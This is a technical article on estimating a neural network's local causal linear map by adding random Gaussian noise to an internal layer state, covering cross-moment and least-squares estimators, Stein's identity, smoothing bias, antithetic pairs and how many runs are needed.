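# Estimating local causal linear maps inside neural networks with random Gaussian interventions

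## What a random intervention on an internal state measures

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. It holds such a list at every layer for every token, often with thousands of entries. Anyone with full access to a running model can read these lists and overwrite them mid-computation. Interpretability researchers rely on both to try to explain why networks behave as they do.

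A researcher can add a small random vector to the internal state at one layer, let the network finish, and record how the output changes. A single run gives little information, but after many runs, each with a fresh random vector, the researcher can fit a matrix that predicts the change in output from the change in the internal state. This matrix estimates the network's local causal linear map at that layer. Estimating it requires only forward runs, not backpropagation, the standard algorithm that computes derivatives by working backwards from the output. The method is more a combination of older techniques from gradient-free optimisation, statistics and work on interventions in networks than a named technique of its own.

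### Cutting the network at one layer

The internal state, h, is the vector of d numbers at a chosen layer and, in a language model, a chosen token position. The downstream function, F, is everything the network computes after that point. It takes h and returns m measured outputs, such as the scores the model gives to a few candidate next tokens, the difference between two such scores, or the whole state at a later layer. The input stays fixed, as do the states at the other token positions of the chosen layer. Later layers still use those states, so they count as part of F. A new prompt therefore changes both h and F.

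A random Gaussian intervention replaces h by h + σε. Here ε is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the noise scale σ sets the size of the disturbance. The noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction of the chosen coordinates. Its typical length is σ√d, which can be a good deal larger than σ suggests: noise of scale 0.1 in a state with 4,096 entries has a length of about 6.4. The quantity to record is the change in output,

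Δ = F(h + σε) − F(h).

### Why adding noise is an intervention

A causal model consists of variables and of mechanisms, the rules that compute each variable from others. To intervene is to override a mechanism. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, takes the network's own computation graph as the causal graph and writes do(Z = z′) for the act of giving a variable Z the value z′ in place of the value its parents would have produced. (The paper expressly does not claim that networks form causal models of their training data. The causal model here is of the network.)

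*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal interpretability, uses the same picture. It measures the importance of an internal component by its indirect effect, which is an output metric with the component at its natural value minus the same metric with the component set to another value. The other value is usually the component's value on a different input, its average over many inputs, or zero. A random Gaussian intervention instead uses the natural value plus noise.

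Activation patching, a standard method of this family, replaces the state at a chosen place in one run with the state at the same place in a run on a different input. The change in output measures the effect of a single displacement, typically a large one, between two states that the network actually reaches. Random interventions instead test many small displacements around one state, in directions not chosen for their meaning.

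*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that fixes a variable to a constant, and a soft intervention as one that gives it a new mechanism. It also defines a broader class, "interventionals", whose new mechanism may depend on the old one. Adding noise belongs to this broader class because the new mechanism computes h as before and then adds σε. For one fixed input, h has only one value, so adding σε is equivalent to setting h to the constant h + σε. Across inputs, setting h to a constant removes the input's effect on h, while adding a vector shifts h and preserves that effect. A second hard intervention on the same variable also replaces the first, whereas two added vectors sum.

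The estimated map can be called causal because a random number generator supplies ε, so nothing in the prompt or in the earlier layers can influence both ε and the output. This is not guaranteed for ordinary activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, gives the example of a state that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The state may have no influence on refusal if earlier layers encode another concept that affects both the state and the refusal.

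Joshi and colleagues distinguish the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it. The estimand here is the response of F to small changes of h, at this h. They accept that overwriting a state can show that intervening there changes a model's rate of refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it identifies *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals). An estimated map supports similarly limited conclusions. If it shows that moving h along some direction v raises the score of the token "sorry", we still don't know whether v stands for refusal, politeness or nothing with a name, or whether any real input would move h along v.

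### Local and linear: the Jacobian

The Jacobian J is the m-by-d matrix of partial derivatives of F at h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as coordinate j of the state changes. For a small displacement δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies control theory to networks, writes out the layer Jacobians for a plain feedforward network. The operating point is the set of values stored at every layer when the network runs on a fixed input. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry of the result, so its Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes at the operating point. By the chain rule, the map from h to the output is the product of these Jacobians over all the layers downstream of h.

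The map is only local because the slopes change with the input, even though the weights stay the same. For example, a downstream function with a single rectified unit might be F(h) = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂). At h = (1, 0) the unit is on and J = (2, −1). At h = (−1, 0) it is off and J = (0, 0), so an estimate made at one of these states would not describe the other.

A map is linear if doubling a displacement doubles the response and two displacements together produce the sum of their separate responses. Every differentiable function behaves this way for infinitesimal changes. Because real noise has a finite size, the estimators below converge to the smoothed Jacobian J_σ. For differentiable F, this is the average of J over the noisy states, which follows from Stein's identity, a result about Gaussian averages. The experimenter has tried only the injected directions, so predicting the response to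 any other direction means assuming that responses add.

Automatic differentiation, the machinery behind backpropagation, can compute J exactly, though software rarely builds the full matrix. It offers two kinds of product instead:

- A Jacobian-vector product, Jv, is the response of all m outputs to a displacement along a chosen internal direction v. Forward-mode differentiation computes it in one pass. With J = (2, −1) and v = (1, 1), it equals 1.
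- A vector-Jacobian product, wᵀJ, is the sensitivity of one chosen combination of outputs, with weights w, to all d coordinates of the state. One backward pass computes it.

The full matrix therefore takes d Jacobian-vector products, one per column, or m vector-Jacobian products, one per row, and these counts can differ greatly. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which builds causal graphs from learned features in language models, notes that a naive version of one of its computations would need a number of backward passes proportional to the width of the model. Rearranging the calculation to use a suitable product reduces this number to one.

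Exact derivatives of a single output number take little computation. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, states that computing a full gradient takes at most four times as much computation as evaluating the function, provided there is memory to store the intermediate results. When only a few outputs matter, there needs to be a specific reason to inject noise instead of running backpropagation, such as software that can only run the model forwards or an interest in steps of finite size.

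### Turning the runs into a matrix

Each random intervention gives a rough Jacobian-vector product along a random direction, since Δ/σ ≈ Jε. It remains to recover J from N such results, with draws ε₁, …, ε_N and changes Δ₁, …, Δ_N. The cross-moment estimator multiplies each change by its own noise vector and averages:

Ĵ_cross = (1 / Nσ) · Σᵢ Δᵢ εᵢᵀ

If F is exactly linear, then Δᵢ = σJεᵢ, and each term of the average becomes J·εᵢεᵢᵀ. The coordinates of ε are independent with variance 1, so εεᵀ averages to the identity matrix, which leaves J.

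The least-squares estimator looks for the matrix A that best predicts the changes from the injected vectors, in the sense of minimising Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ − σAεᵢ‖². Its solution is

Ĵ_LS = (1/σ) · (Σᵢ Δᵢ εᵢᵀ) · (Σᵢ εᵢεᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the draws span all d dimensions, so N must be at least d. The cross-moment estimator can be computed from a single draw, though the estimate may be poor.

In practice the procedure runs as follows.

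1. Run the network on the chosen input and store h and F(h).
2. Draw a fresh ε from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions.
3. Run the network again from the chosen layer onwards, with h + σε in place of h, and record Δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N pairs of ε and Δ.
5. For the cross-moment estimate, multiply each Δ by its transposed ε, average the products and divide by σ. For the least-squares estimate, regress the changes Δ on the vectors σε, without an intercept.

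Subtracting F(h) in step 3 does not change the expected value of the cross-moment estimate, because ε averages to zero, but it greatly reduces the scatter. If F(h) = 50 and σ = 0.01, every unsubtracted product contains a stray term of 5,000 times ε, which only a huge number of draws would average away. Nesterov uses the subtracted form because it stays bounded as the noise shrinks.

Antithetic pairs alter step 3. The researcher runs the network at both h + σε and h − σε and records half the difference,

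Δ = ½ · [F(h + σε) − F(h − σε)].

In the expansion of F around h, every even-order term, including F(h) and the curvature, has the same value in both runs and cancels in their difference. The linear term remains, along with the cubic and other odd-order terms. A pair requires two runs per draw instead of one, but no run at h itself. Steps 4 and 5 don't change, so either estimator can use pairs.

### A worked example in two dimensions

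Let F(h) = 2h₁ − h₂, so that J = (2, −1) everywhere, and let σ = 1. Three draws give:

| Noise ε | Change Δ | Product Δ·ε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| (−0.5, 1) | −2 | (1, −2) |
| (0.3, −1.2) | 1.8 | (0.54, −2.16) |

The products add up to (3.04, −3.41), and dividing by 3 gives a cross-moment estimate of about (1.01, −1.14). The first coefficient is about half its true size, so the two coordinates look almost equally important. Least squares recovers the true coefficients, (2, −1), exactly.

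The two estimates differ, despite using the same data, because the formulas above imply Ĵ_cross = Ĵ_LS·S, where S is the average of εεᵀ over the draws. S approaches the identity matrix as the number of draws grows, but after these three draws its diagonal entries are 0.45 and 0.90 and its off-diagonal entries are −0.12. The noise in the first coordinate happened to be smaller than expected, and the two coordinates were slightly correlated. Least squares corrects for the observed S, while the cross-moment estimator is computed as if S were the identity. Antithetic pairs would not help here, because with a linear F they yield the same three changes and hence the same 1.01 and −1.14.

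Antithetic pairs do help when F is curved. With a squared term added, F(h) = 2h₁ − h₂ + h₁², the Jacobian at h = (0, 0) is still (2, −1), but the changes are now 2.5, −1.75 and 1.89. Least squares returns roughly (2.76, −0.66), because a linear fit can only account for the curvature by changing its slopes. Antithetic pairs cancel the squared term, so the half-differences are again 1.5, −2 and 1.8, and least squares recovers (2, −1). Least squares therefore corrects for an uneven sample of directions, while antithetic pairs remove the error from even-order curvature.

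### Where the procedure comes from

The idea of disturbing everything at once comes from zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises functions that one can evaluate but not differentiate. The classical approach nudges one parameter at a time, so each gradient estimate requires 2p measurements for p parameters. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes an alternative he introduced in 1992. It nudges all parameters together by a random vector, measures the function on both sides, and divides the difference by each component of the vector. This takes two measurements regardless of the number of parameters. In a simulated wastewater plant whose neural-network controller had 412 weights, the method used 2 evaluations per step instead of 824, with similar accuracy after the first few steps.

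Spall's estimator differs from the Gaussian one in that it divides by the components of the random perturbation. This is hazardous when a component can fall close to zero, so his conditions rule out normally distributed noise, and he recommends random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Dividing by ±1 is the same as multiplying by it, so with that choice his formula becomes the antithetic cross-moment estimator with random signs in place of Gaussian draws.

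Nesterov multiplies by the random direction rather than dividing by it, which makes Gaussian vectors safe to use. He defines the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed function and gives three random estimates based on it, each a scalar times the random direction. In the terms used above, for a single output, the estimate with a one-sided difference is one draw of the cross-moment estimator, the one with a symmetric difference is one antithetic pair, and the one with an exact directional derivative uses one Jacobian-vector product along ε. The later journal article, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2015), keeps the main result that such methods usually need at most n times more iterations than ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables.

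Neither line of work was meant to estimate the gradient at one point for its own sake. Spall claims that one random change of all variables is as informative as a full round of one-at-a-time changes, but he stresses the qualifier "for optimization". An optimiser takes many steps, so errors in its successive estimates average out. A researcher who wants the matrix at one fixed state has to average repeated estimates at that state.

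LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, is an earlier method for fitting a simple model to a network's responses near one point. It perturbs an input, collects the network's outputs and fits an interpretable model, such as a linear regression, to them. Geiger and colleagues formalise its measure of success as the average distance between the two models' outputs over inputs close to the original. Minimising this average gives the least-squares estimator when the nearby inputs are replaced with h + σε, the distance is squared error and the simple model is restricted to linear maps.

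Mueller and colleagues class LIME as a correlational method. Geiger and colleagues argue that feeding a model a chosen input is itself an intervention, so agreement on local behaviour is a causal matter. This seems right for inputs, but it doesn't extend to the model's internals. As Geiger and colleagues also point out, LIME gives identical explanations for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside.

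Perturbing an internal state instead of the input gives access to the inside of the network, but it has drawbacks. LIME's inputs are typically words or image patches, so a reader can interpret their coefficients. The coordinates of h usually have no such meaning, so the columns of the estimated matrix explain little by themselves. Whether noise is isotropic also depends on the coordinates. If one coordinate is rescaled, noise with equal variance in every coordinate perturbs the state differently. Finally, the earlier layers may never produce anything like h + σε on a real input, in which case the map describes how F responds to states it would not otherwise receive.

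The matrix also depends on the position of the cut, because it covers everything downstream, including any reaction to the disturbance itself. If later layers partly compensate for damage to an earlier one, which is the self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* studies, the recorded Δ is what remains after that compensation. A small entry in the matrix can therefore mean either that the output does not depend on a direction, or that it does and something downstream compensates. One way to distinguish these cases is to also measure the state of an intermediate layer under the same injected noise.

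## What the estimate converges to, and how noise size changes it

At a fixed noise scale σ, more runs reduce the sampling error in the estimated matrix, which converges to the smoothed Jacobian J_σ rather than the Jacobian J. The two matrices are equal when the downstream function F is linear. Otherwise, the gap between them depends on σ and on how F's Jacobian varies near h, and one matrix can show a strong effect where the other shows none.

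### Stein's identity

The cross-moment estimator only multiplies outputs by noise, so it may seem odd that derivatives come out of it. The explanation lies in the normal density φ(ε) = exp(−ε²/2)/√(2π), whose slope is φ′(ε) = −ε·φ(ε). Multiplying by ε therefore amounts to differentiating the density, apart from the sign, and integration by parts moves the derivative onto the function. For one variable and a differentiable function g,

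E[g(ε)·ε] = ∫ g(ε) ε φ(ε) dε = −∫ g(ε) φ′(ε) dε = ∫ g′(ε) φ(ε) dε = E[g′(ε)].

Integration by parts also produces a boundary term, g·φ evaluated at plus and minus infinity, which is zero unless g grows extremely fast. *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same derivation for a normal variable with any mean and variance.

In d dimensions the argument applies to one coordinate of ε at a time, with the others held fixed. Take g to be output i of F(h + σε). Its derivative with respect to ε_j is σ times entry (i, j) of the Jacobian at the disturbed state, so

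(1/σ) · E[F(h + σε) εᵀ] = E[J(h + σε)] = J_σ.

The left side is the expected value of one term of the cross-moment estimator, because subtracting F(h) does not change the expected value. Nesterov's gradient-free estimator uses the same identity, as *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) notes.

J_σ is also the exact Jacobian of the smoothed function F_σ(h) = E[F(h + σε)], which averages F's outputs over the noise. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) accordingly calls the estimator unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function and biased for the gradient of the original. This description still holds when F has jumps, which the average of J does not capture.

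The identity depends on the noise being Gaussian. For F(h) = h³ at h = 0, the cross-moment estimator with Gaussian noise converges to 3σ², which is also the average of the derivative 3h² over the disturbed states. With Spall's random signs, the average derivative is still 3σ², but the estimator converges to σ². For noise with another smooth density, the estimator needs a different multiplier, the score (minus the gradient of the log density). Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the score to natural inputs in *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method*.

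### Why least squares has the same limit

Dividing both sums in the least-squares formula by N turns them into averages. The average of Δεᵀ converges to σJ_σ by Stein's identity, and the average of εεᵀ converges to the identity matrix. The estimate therefore converges to J_σ, the matrix that predicts the output's response to random displacements of scale σ with the lowest mean squared error.

The cross-moment and least-squares estimators agree only in the limit of many draws. The cross-moment estimator has mean J_σ for any number of draws, but least squares can be biased when draws are few. For example, for F(h) = h³ at h = 0, the least-squares estimate is σ² · Σε⁴/Σε², which converges to 3σ². With one draw, the estimate is σ²ε², which has mean σ².

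### How far J_σ lies from J

For a smooth F, expanding the Jacobian around h gives

J(h + σε) = J + σ Σₖ εₖ ∂ₖJ + (σ²/2) Σₖₗ εₖεₗ ∂ₖ∂ₗJ + …

Averaging over the noise removes the term in σ, because each εₖ has mean zero. In the next term the products εₖεₗ average to 1 when k = l and to 0 otherwise. The term in σ³ vanishes by symmetry. What remains is

J_σ = J + (σ²/2) Σₖ ∂²J/∂hₖ² + terms of order σ⁴.

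The sum is the entrywise Laplacian of J. It involves third derivatives of F, so second-order curvature causes no bias. If F is quadratic, J changes linearly with h, so its values on opposite sides of h average to its value at h, and J_σ = J at any σ. The least-squares error in the earlier example with an added h₁² came from using only three draws, and more draws would have removed it.

The estimate is biased for a cubic function such as F(h) = h³. The smoothed slope is 3h² + 3σ², so at σ = 0.1 it exceeds the true slope by 0.03 everywhere. This bias remains however many samples an estimator of J_σ uses. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* uses this function and this σ to compare estimators with no subtraction, a one-sided difference and a symmetric difference. The two that take differences have smaller errors and remain more stable as σ shrinks.

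The Laplacian adds up d terms, so the bias can be large even when σ looks small. Suppose all d of the second derivatives of some entry of J equal c. The leading bias in that entry is then σ²dc/2, which for σ = 0.1 and d = 4,096 is about 20c. With noise in a single coordinate it would be 0.005c. (In a real network the second derivatives may differ in sign and partly cancel.)

A cruder bound requires less smoothness. Suppose J is L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the state by a distance r changes J by at most Lr. Then

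‖J_σ − J‖ ≤ E‖J(h + σε) − J(h)‖ ≤ Lσ · E‖ε‖ ≤ Lσ√d.

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the length of an average is at most the average length. The last step holds because ‖ε‖² averages to d. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), a paper on gradient-free reinforcement learning, proves its bound on the smoothed gradient this way. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) adds a bound of dMσ² for a single output whose second derivatives are M-Lipschitz. This bound matches the σ² rate of the expansion. If measurements of F are noisy, both bounds in that paper also have a term that grows as σ shrinks, so the smallest possible σ is not necessarily the best.

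These are worst-case bounds. For example, a quadratic F has a positive L but no bias. The Lipschitz bound does not apply to a network of rectified units, because its Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so no finite L exists.

By the chain rule, J is the product of the downstream layers' Jacobians, but J_σ is generally not the product of their smoothed Jacobians. If one layer squares its input and the next squares the result, then F(h) = h⁴ and the smoothed slope is 4h³ + 12hσ². Smoothing each layer separately and multiplying the slopes gives 4h³. At h = 1 and σ = 0.5, these slopes are 7 and 4. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable physics simulation, makes the same distinction between smoothing each step of a simulation and smoothing its overall result. A researcher who wants J_σ across several layers therefore has to inject the noise at h and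 let it pass through all of them.

### What antithetic pairs cancel and what they leave

Using antithetic pairs doesn't change what the estimate converges to. Since −ε has the same distribution as ε, applying Stein's identity to half the difference between the two runs gives J_σ again. The pairs reduce scatter by cancelling the even-order terms. These terms would have averaged to zero anyway, because multiplying each by ε makes it an odd function of the noise.

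The reduction can be very large. Take F(h) = ½‖h‖² at h = 0, with d = 4,096 and σ = 0.01. Both J and J_σ are zero, but a one-sided draw returns (σ/2)‖ε‖²ε, a vector of length about 1,300, and these vectors average out only over many draws. An antithetic pair returns exactly zero every time. The remainder bound in *The Cost of Mismatch* allows errors of this size for any function with an L-Lipschitz gradient. The bound is (Lσ/2)‖ε‖³ per one-sided draw, which grows like d^1.5, while the bias is at most Lσ√d.

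The third-order term is odd, so pairing ε with −ε does not cancel it. For F(h) = h³ at h = 0, a pair yields the same σ³ε³ as a one-sided difference, and the slope estimate still averages 3σ² instead of the true value, 0. A smaller σ reduces this error. Combining the estimates at noise scales σ and 2σ also reduces it, because (4J_σ − J_2σ)/3 cancels the σ² term when F is smooth.

Software for gradient-free training differs in how it scales the pairs. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) compares code that divides the full difference by 2σ, which is exactly unbiased for the smoothed gradient, with code that divides by σ and so returns twice that gradient. In training, the learning rate absorbs the factor of 2. Estimating a Jacobian involves no learning rate, so someone who used the code that divides by σ would report every effect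 at double its size.

The even part of the response, which the pairs discard, determines the second derivatives of the smoothed function. For a single output, multiplying F(h + σε) by εεᵀ − I, averaging over ε, and dividing by σ² gives the matrix of these derivatives. This follows from applying Stein's identity a second time, as *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) also does.

### A rectified unit just below its threshold

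Let F(h) = max(0, h) and h = −0.1. The unit is off, so the gradient is 0. Under noise the slope is 1 whenever the disturbed state lands above zero and 0 otherwise, so the smoothed slope is the probability of landing above zero:

J_σ = P(h + σε > 0) = Φ(h/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At σ = 0.1 this is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16, and at σ = 1 it is Φ(−0.1) ≈ 0.46. The smoothed function itself is hΦ(h/σ) + σφ(h/σ), a formula that *Fermi-Dirac machines as quantizations of neurons* (2026) uses as an activation function in its own right.

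The expansion in σ misses this effect because every derivative of F at −0.1 is zero, so it gives a smoothed slope of zero to every order. Combining two noise scales doesn't help much. With σ = 0.1 and 0.2, the formula above returns about 0.11 instead of zero. The smoothed slope becomes negligible only when σ is well below the distance to the threshold. At σ = 0.02, it is Φ(−5), which is less than one in a million.

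A unit that reads many coordinates behaves in the same way, except that its weights rescale the noise. For F(h) = max(0, w·h),

J_σ = Φ(w·h / (σ‖w‖)) · w.

The earlier unit max(0, 2h₁ − h₂) is on at h = (1, 0) and off at h = (−1, 0). At σ = 1, its smoothed Jacobians at these two states are roughly (1.63, −0.81) and (0.37, −0.19), which point in the same direction but differ in size. As σ grows further, both approach (1, −0.5), so larger noise makes the estimate less specific to the state h.

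### A hard step

Now let F(h) be 1 for h ≥ 0 and 0 for h < 0. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. The average of J over disturbed states is therefore zero at any σ. The cross-moment estimator converges to something else. The output is 1 exactly when ε ≥ −h/σ, so

(1/σ) · E[F(h + σε)·ε] = (1/σ) ∫ ε φ(ε) dε over ε ≥ −h/σ = φ(h/σ)/σ.

This is the slope of F_σ(h) = Φ(h/σ), the smoothed step. The two averages differ because integration by parts fails at the jump. Splitting the integral there leaves a boundary term equal to the height of the jump times the density at that point, and the slope equals this term.

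| σ | Rectified unit at h = −0.1 | Step at h = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

As σ grows, the smoothed slope of the step rises until σ equals the distance to the jump, then falls. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a single estimate of 0.4 whether the jump is small and nearby or large and farther away.

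The derivative form of Stein's identity therefore requires more than differentiability at almost every point. *Fully Zeroth-Order Bilevel Programming via Gaussian Smoothing* (2024) states it for "almost-differentiable" functions whose gradient has finite average length. Rectified units satisfy this condition because they have kinks but no jumps. Networks that route tokens between sub-networks or round their numbers can violate it. An ordinary network can also violate it if the measured output is yes-or-no, such as whether the model refused.

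In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) use the step to compare averaged gradients with averaged function values in robotics. They point out that the sampled gradients are all zero, so their variance is also zero. A researcher who judged reliability by variance would therefore be certain of a wrong answer.

In practice, the difficulty remains even when the step is made continuous. Suh and colleagues call the resulting error "empirical bias". The averaged gradient is right in expectation, but nearly all of its value comes from rare samples. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001 around zero, with h = −0.1 and σ = 0.1. A disturbed state lands on this ramp, where the slope is 1,000, about 0.24% of the time. In 100 draws, there is a 78% chance that none lands on the ramp and the averaged gradient is exactly zero.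 About 16 of 100 forward runs end up beyond the ramp, however, so the cross-moment estimate does reflect the change in output.

### SmoothGrad and LIME

Interpretability researchers had been using both routes to J_σ, on inputs, before anyone connected them. SmoothGrad averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of an input in order to get a cleaner picture of which features matter. LIME uses only the outputs. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a variant they call C-LIME have the same expected explanation. For a noisy input a, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ around the original, both equal

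Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)).

This follows from Stein's identity for SmoothGrad and from minimising the squared error for C-LIME. When Σ = σ²I and the input is the internal state, the formula is one row of J_σ. C-LIME is then the least-squares estimator with an intercept, and the intercept makes no difference in the limit.

The result applies to a simplified version of LIME. The features are continuous, both methods use the same Gaussian noise, every sample has equal weight, and the fitted model is linear. There is no complexity penalty, and the features are not discretised as they are by default in LIME's software. Some of these conditions strongly affect the estimate. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues add a squared penalty with strength λ and obtain (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a)). With isotropic noise, the penalty multiplies the whole map by σ²/(σ² + λ). At σ = 0.1, a penalty of λ = 0.01 halves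 every estimated effect.

The noise need not be isotropic, because the theorem holds for any invertible Σ. With anisotropic noise, least squares still converges to an average Jacobian, but averages over a neighbourhood stretched in some directions. The cross-moment estimator requires explicit multiplication by Σ⁻¹.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, and the version of Stein's lemma behind it requires only that derivatives exist almost everywhere and have finite averages. The step function meets that condition but contradicts the theorem, because SmoothGrad returns 0 for it and C-LIME returns φ(h/σ)/σ. Their experiments avoid the problem because they use small networks with a continuous activation function. On three datasets with 2 to 15 features, the two explanations converged as the number of perturbations grew and were close by about 100, with faster convergence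 for smaller noise. Internal states with thousands of coordinates are a much harder case.

The same paper shows that nearby points receive similar explanations. If no gradient is longer than G, moving the point by a distance r changes the expected explanation by at most Gr/σ. The paper gives the bound as Gr/(2σ) because its proof drops a factor of 2. This smaller bound fails for f(x) = |x|, where G = 1 and the smoothed slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at x = 0, more than the stated 0.5/σ.

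### Which number answers which question

Agarwal and colleagues give the usual argument for smoothing, which is that a network's derivative may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so its value at one point would be less meaningful than an average over the neighbourhood. Whether the average is preferable depends on the question. For the rectified unit at h = −0.1, J is the right choice for predicting the effect of an arbitrarily small change. Its value, 0, is exactly right for any displacement smaller than 0.1. J_σ is the right choice for describing how the output tends to vary with random disturbances of scale 1, and its value is 0.46.

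Neither matrix gives the effect of a particular finite displacement. Pushing this unit's input up by 1 raises the output by 0.9, and pushing it down by 1 leaves the output unchanged. The smoothed slope predicts changes of +0.46 and −0.46. Both predictions are wrong, although 0.46 is close to half the difference between the two outcomes. If you know the displacement v in advance, you can measure its effect directly with one extra run at h + v.

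In high dimensions, J_σ also measures each direction's effect while noise moves all the others. Consider a rectified unit that reads 4,096 coordinates with a weight of 0.1 each and has a total input 0.5 below its threshold. Noise with σ = 0.1 in every coordinate gives that total a standard deviation of 0.64, so the unit turns on in about 22% of runs and every coordinate gets a smoothed slope of 0.022. Moving one coordinate alone by 0.1 changes the total by 0.01 and leaves the unit off. That coordinate would have to move by 5, or 50σ, to turn the unit on by itself.

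## How many interventions a reliable estimate needs

The noise scale σ determines which matrix the estimate converges to, and the number of draws N determines how close it gets. Suppose F is exactly linear and the state has 768 entries, as in the smallest GPT-2 language model. Least squares then recovers the map exactly from 768 draws, while the cross-moment estimator needs about 76,900 to come within 10%.

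### Cross-moment error on a linear function

If F is linear, then Δ = σJε and the cross-moment estimate is JS, where S is the average of εεᵀ over the draws. The error is therefore J(S − I). Because the draws are independent and each εεᵀ has mean I,

E[(S − I)²] = (1/N) · (E[(εεᵀ)²] − I).

The product (εεᵀ)² equals ‖ε‖²εεᵀ. Its first diagonal entry is ε₁²(ε₁² + … + ε_d²), whose mean is 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2, since E[ε₁⁴] = 3 and each of the other products has mean 1. The remaining diagonal entries have the same mean, and the off-diagonal entries average to zero by symmetry. So E[(S − I)²] is (d + 1)/N times the identity, and

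E‖Ĵ_cross − J‖_F² = ((d + 1)/N) · ‖J‖_F².

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The noise scale does not appear in the formula, so weaker noise does not reduce this error. A relative error of 10% means a relative squared error of 0.01, which gives N = 769/0.01 = 76,900 interventions. For a state with 4,096 entries, N is 409,700.

*A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* derives the same formula for a single output and includes a simulation that agrees with it. For a linear function of 32 variables, the formula gives a root-mean-square relative error of 0.51 with 128 draws. In 10,000 simulated estimates using 128 draws each, the relative error was below 0.5 about half the time. In simulated estimates using a single draw, it was never below 1.

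The same paper bounds the number of draws needed to keep the error within a chosen fraction with a chosen probability. For d = 768 entries, a 10% error and a 5% chance of failure, its lower bound for linear functions is about 42,500 draws. Its general guarantee, which also covers curved functions, requires about 15 million. Much of that excess comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose because it uses only the variance. The paper's formula for the fourth moment of the error suggests a more realistic figure of roughly 83,000 draws for one output of a linear function, because the squared error then varies by only about √(2/d) of its mean, or 5% here.

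When the number of draws N is less than d + 1, the expected squared error exceeds ‖J‖_F², the error from reporting a matrix of zeros. Multiplying the estimate by N/(N + d + 1) lowers the relative squared error to (d + 1)/(N + d + 1), which is always below 1. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about gradient estimates from a few random directions. The popular scaling factor, the dimension divided by the number of directions, comes from an unbiased estimator but may give worse error bounds than no scaling.

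When the N random directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the estimate without the rescaling factor is the part of J that lies along those directions. Its expected relative squared error is 1 − N/d. With the factor, the expected error is d/N − 1. When N is a quarter of d, these errors are 0.75 and 3. Rescaling multiplies every entry by the same number, so it changes reported effect sizes but not which entries look largest.

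### What least squares gains

In the noiseless linear case, d independent directions determine J completely, and Gaussian draws are independent with probability 1. Measurements with residuals need more. Suppose Δᵢ = σJεᵢ + ηᵢ, where each output's residual has mean 0 and variance τ² and is independent of the injected noise. For given draws, the expected squared error in one row of the least-squares estimate is

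(τ²/σ²) · tr[(Σᵢ εᵢεᵢᵀ)⁻¹].

For Gaussian draws the inverse has mean I/(N − d − 1), provided that N exceeds d + 1. Its trace therefore has mean d/(N − d − 1), and adding up the m rows gives

E‖Ĵ_LS − J‖_F² = mdτ² / (σ²(N − d − 1)).

With exactly d draws, even the slightest residual makes the expected squared error infinite, because some direction will by chance have received hardly any noise. In *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, Mourtada (2019) gives the same d/(N − d − 1) factor for Gaussian inputs and proves that, for independent draws from any distribution, no estimator can guarantee a factor below d/(N − d + 1). Gaussian noise is therefore close to the best choice among independent draws.

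Let r = mτ²/(σ²‖J‖_F²) be the residual variance divided by the variance of the linear response, both summed over outputs. The relative squared error is (d + 1 + rd)/N for the cross-moment estimator and rd/(N − d − 1) for least squares. Residuals contribute the rd/N term in the cross-moment error. The table lists the square roots of these errors for d = 768 and r = 0.05, where the linear map explains about 95% of the variance.

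| Draws | Cross-moment error | Least-squares error |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100% | 111% |
| 1,536 | 73% | 22% |
| 7,680 | 32% | 7% |
| 76,900 | 10% | 2% |

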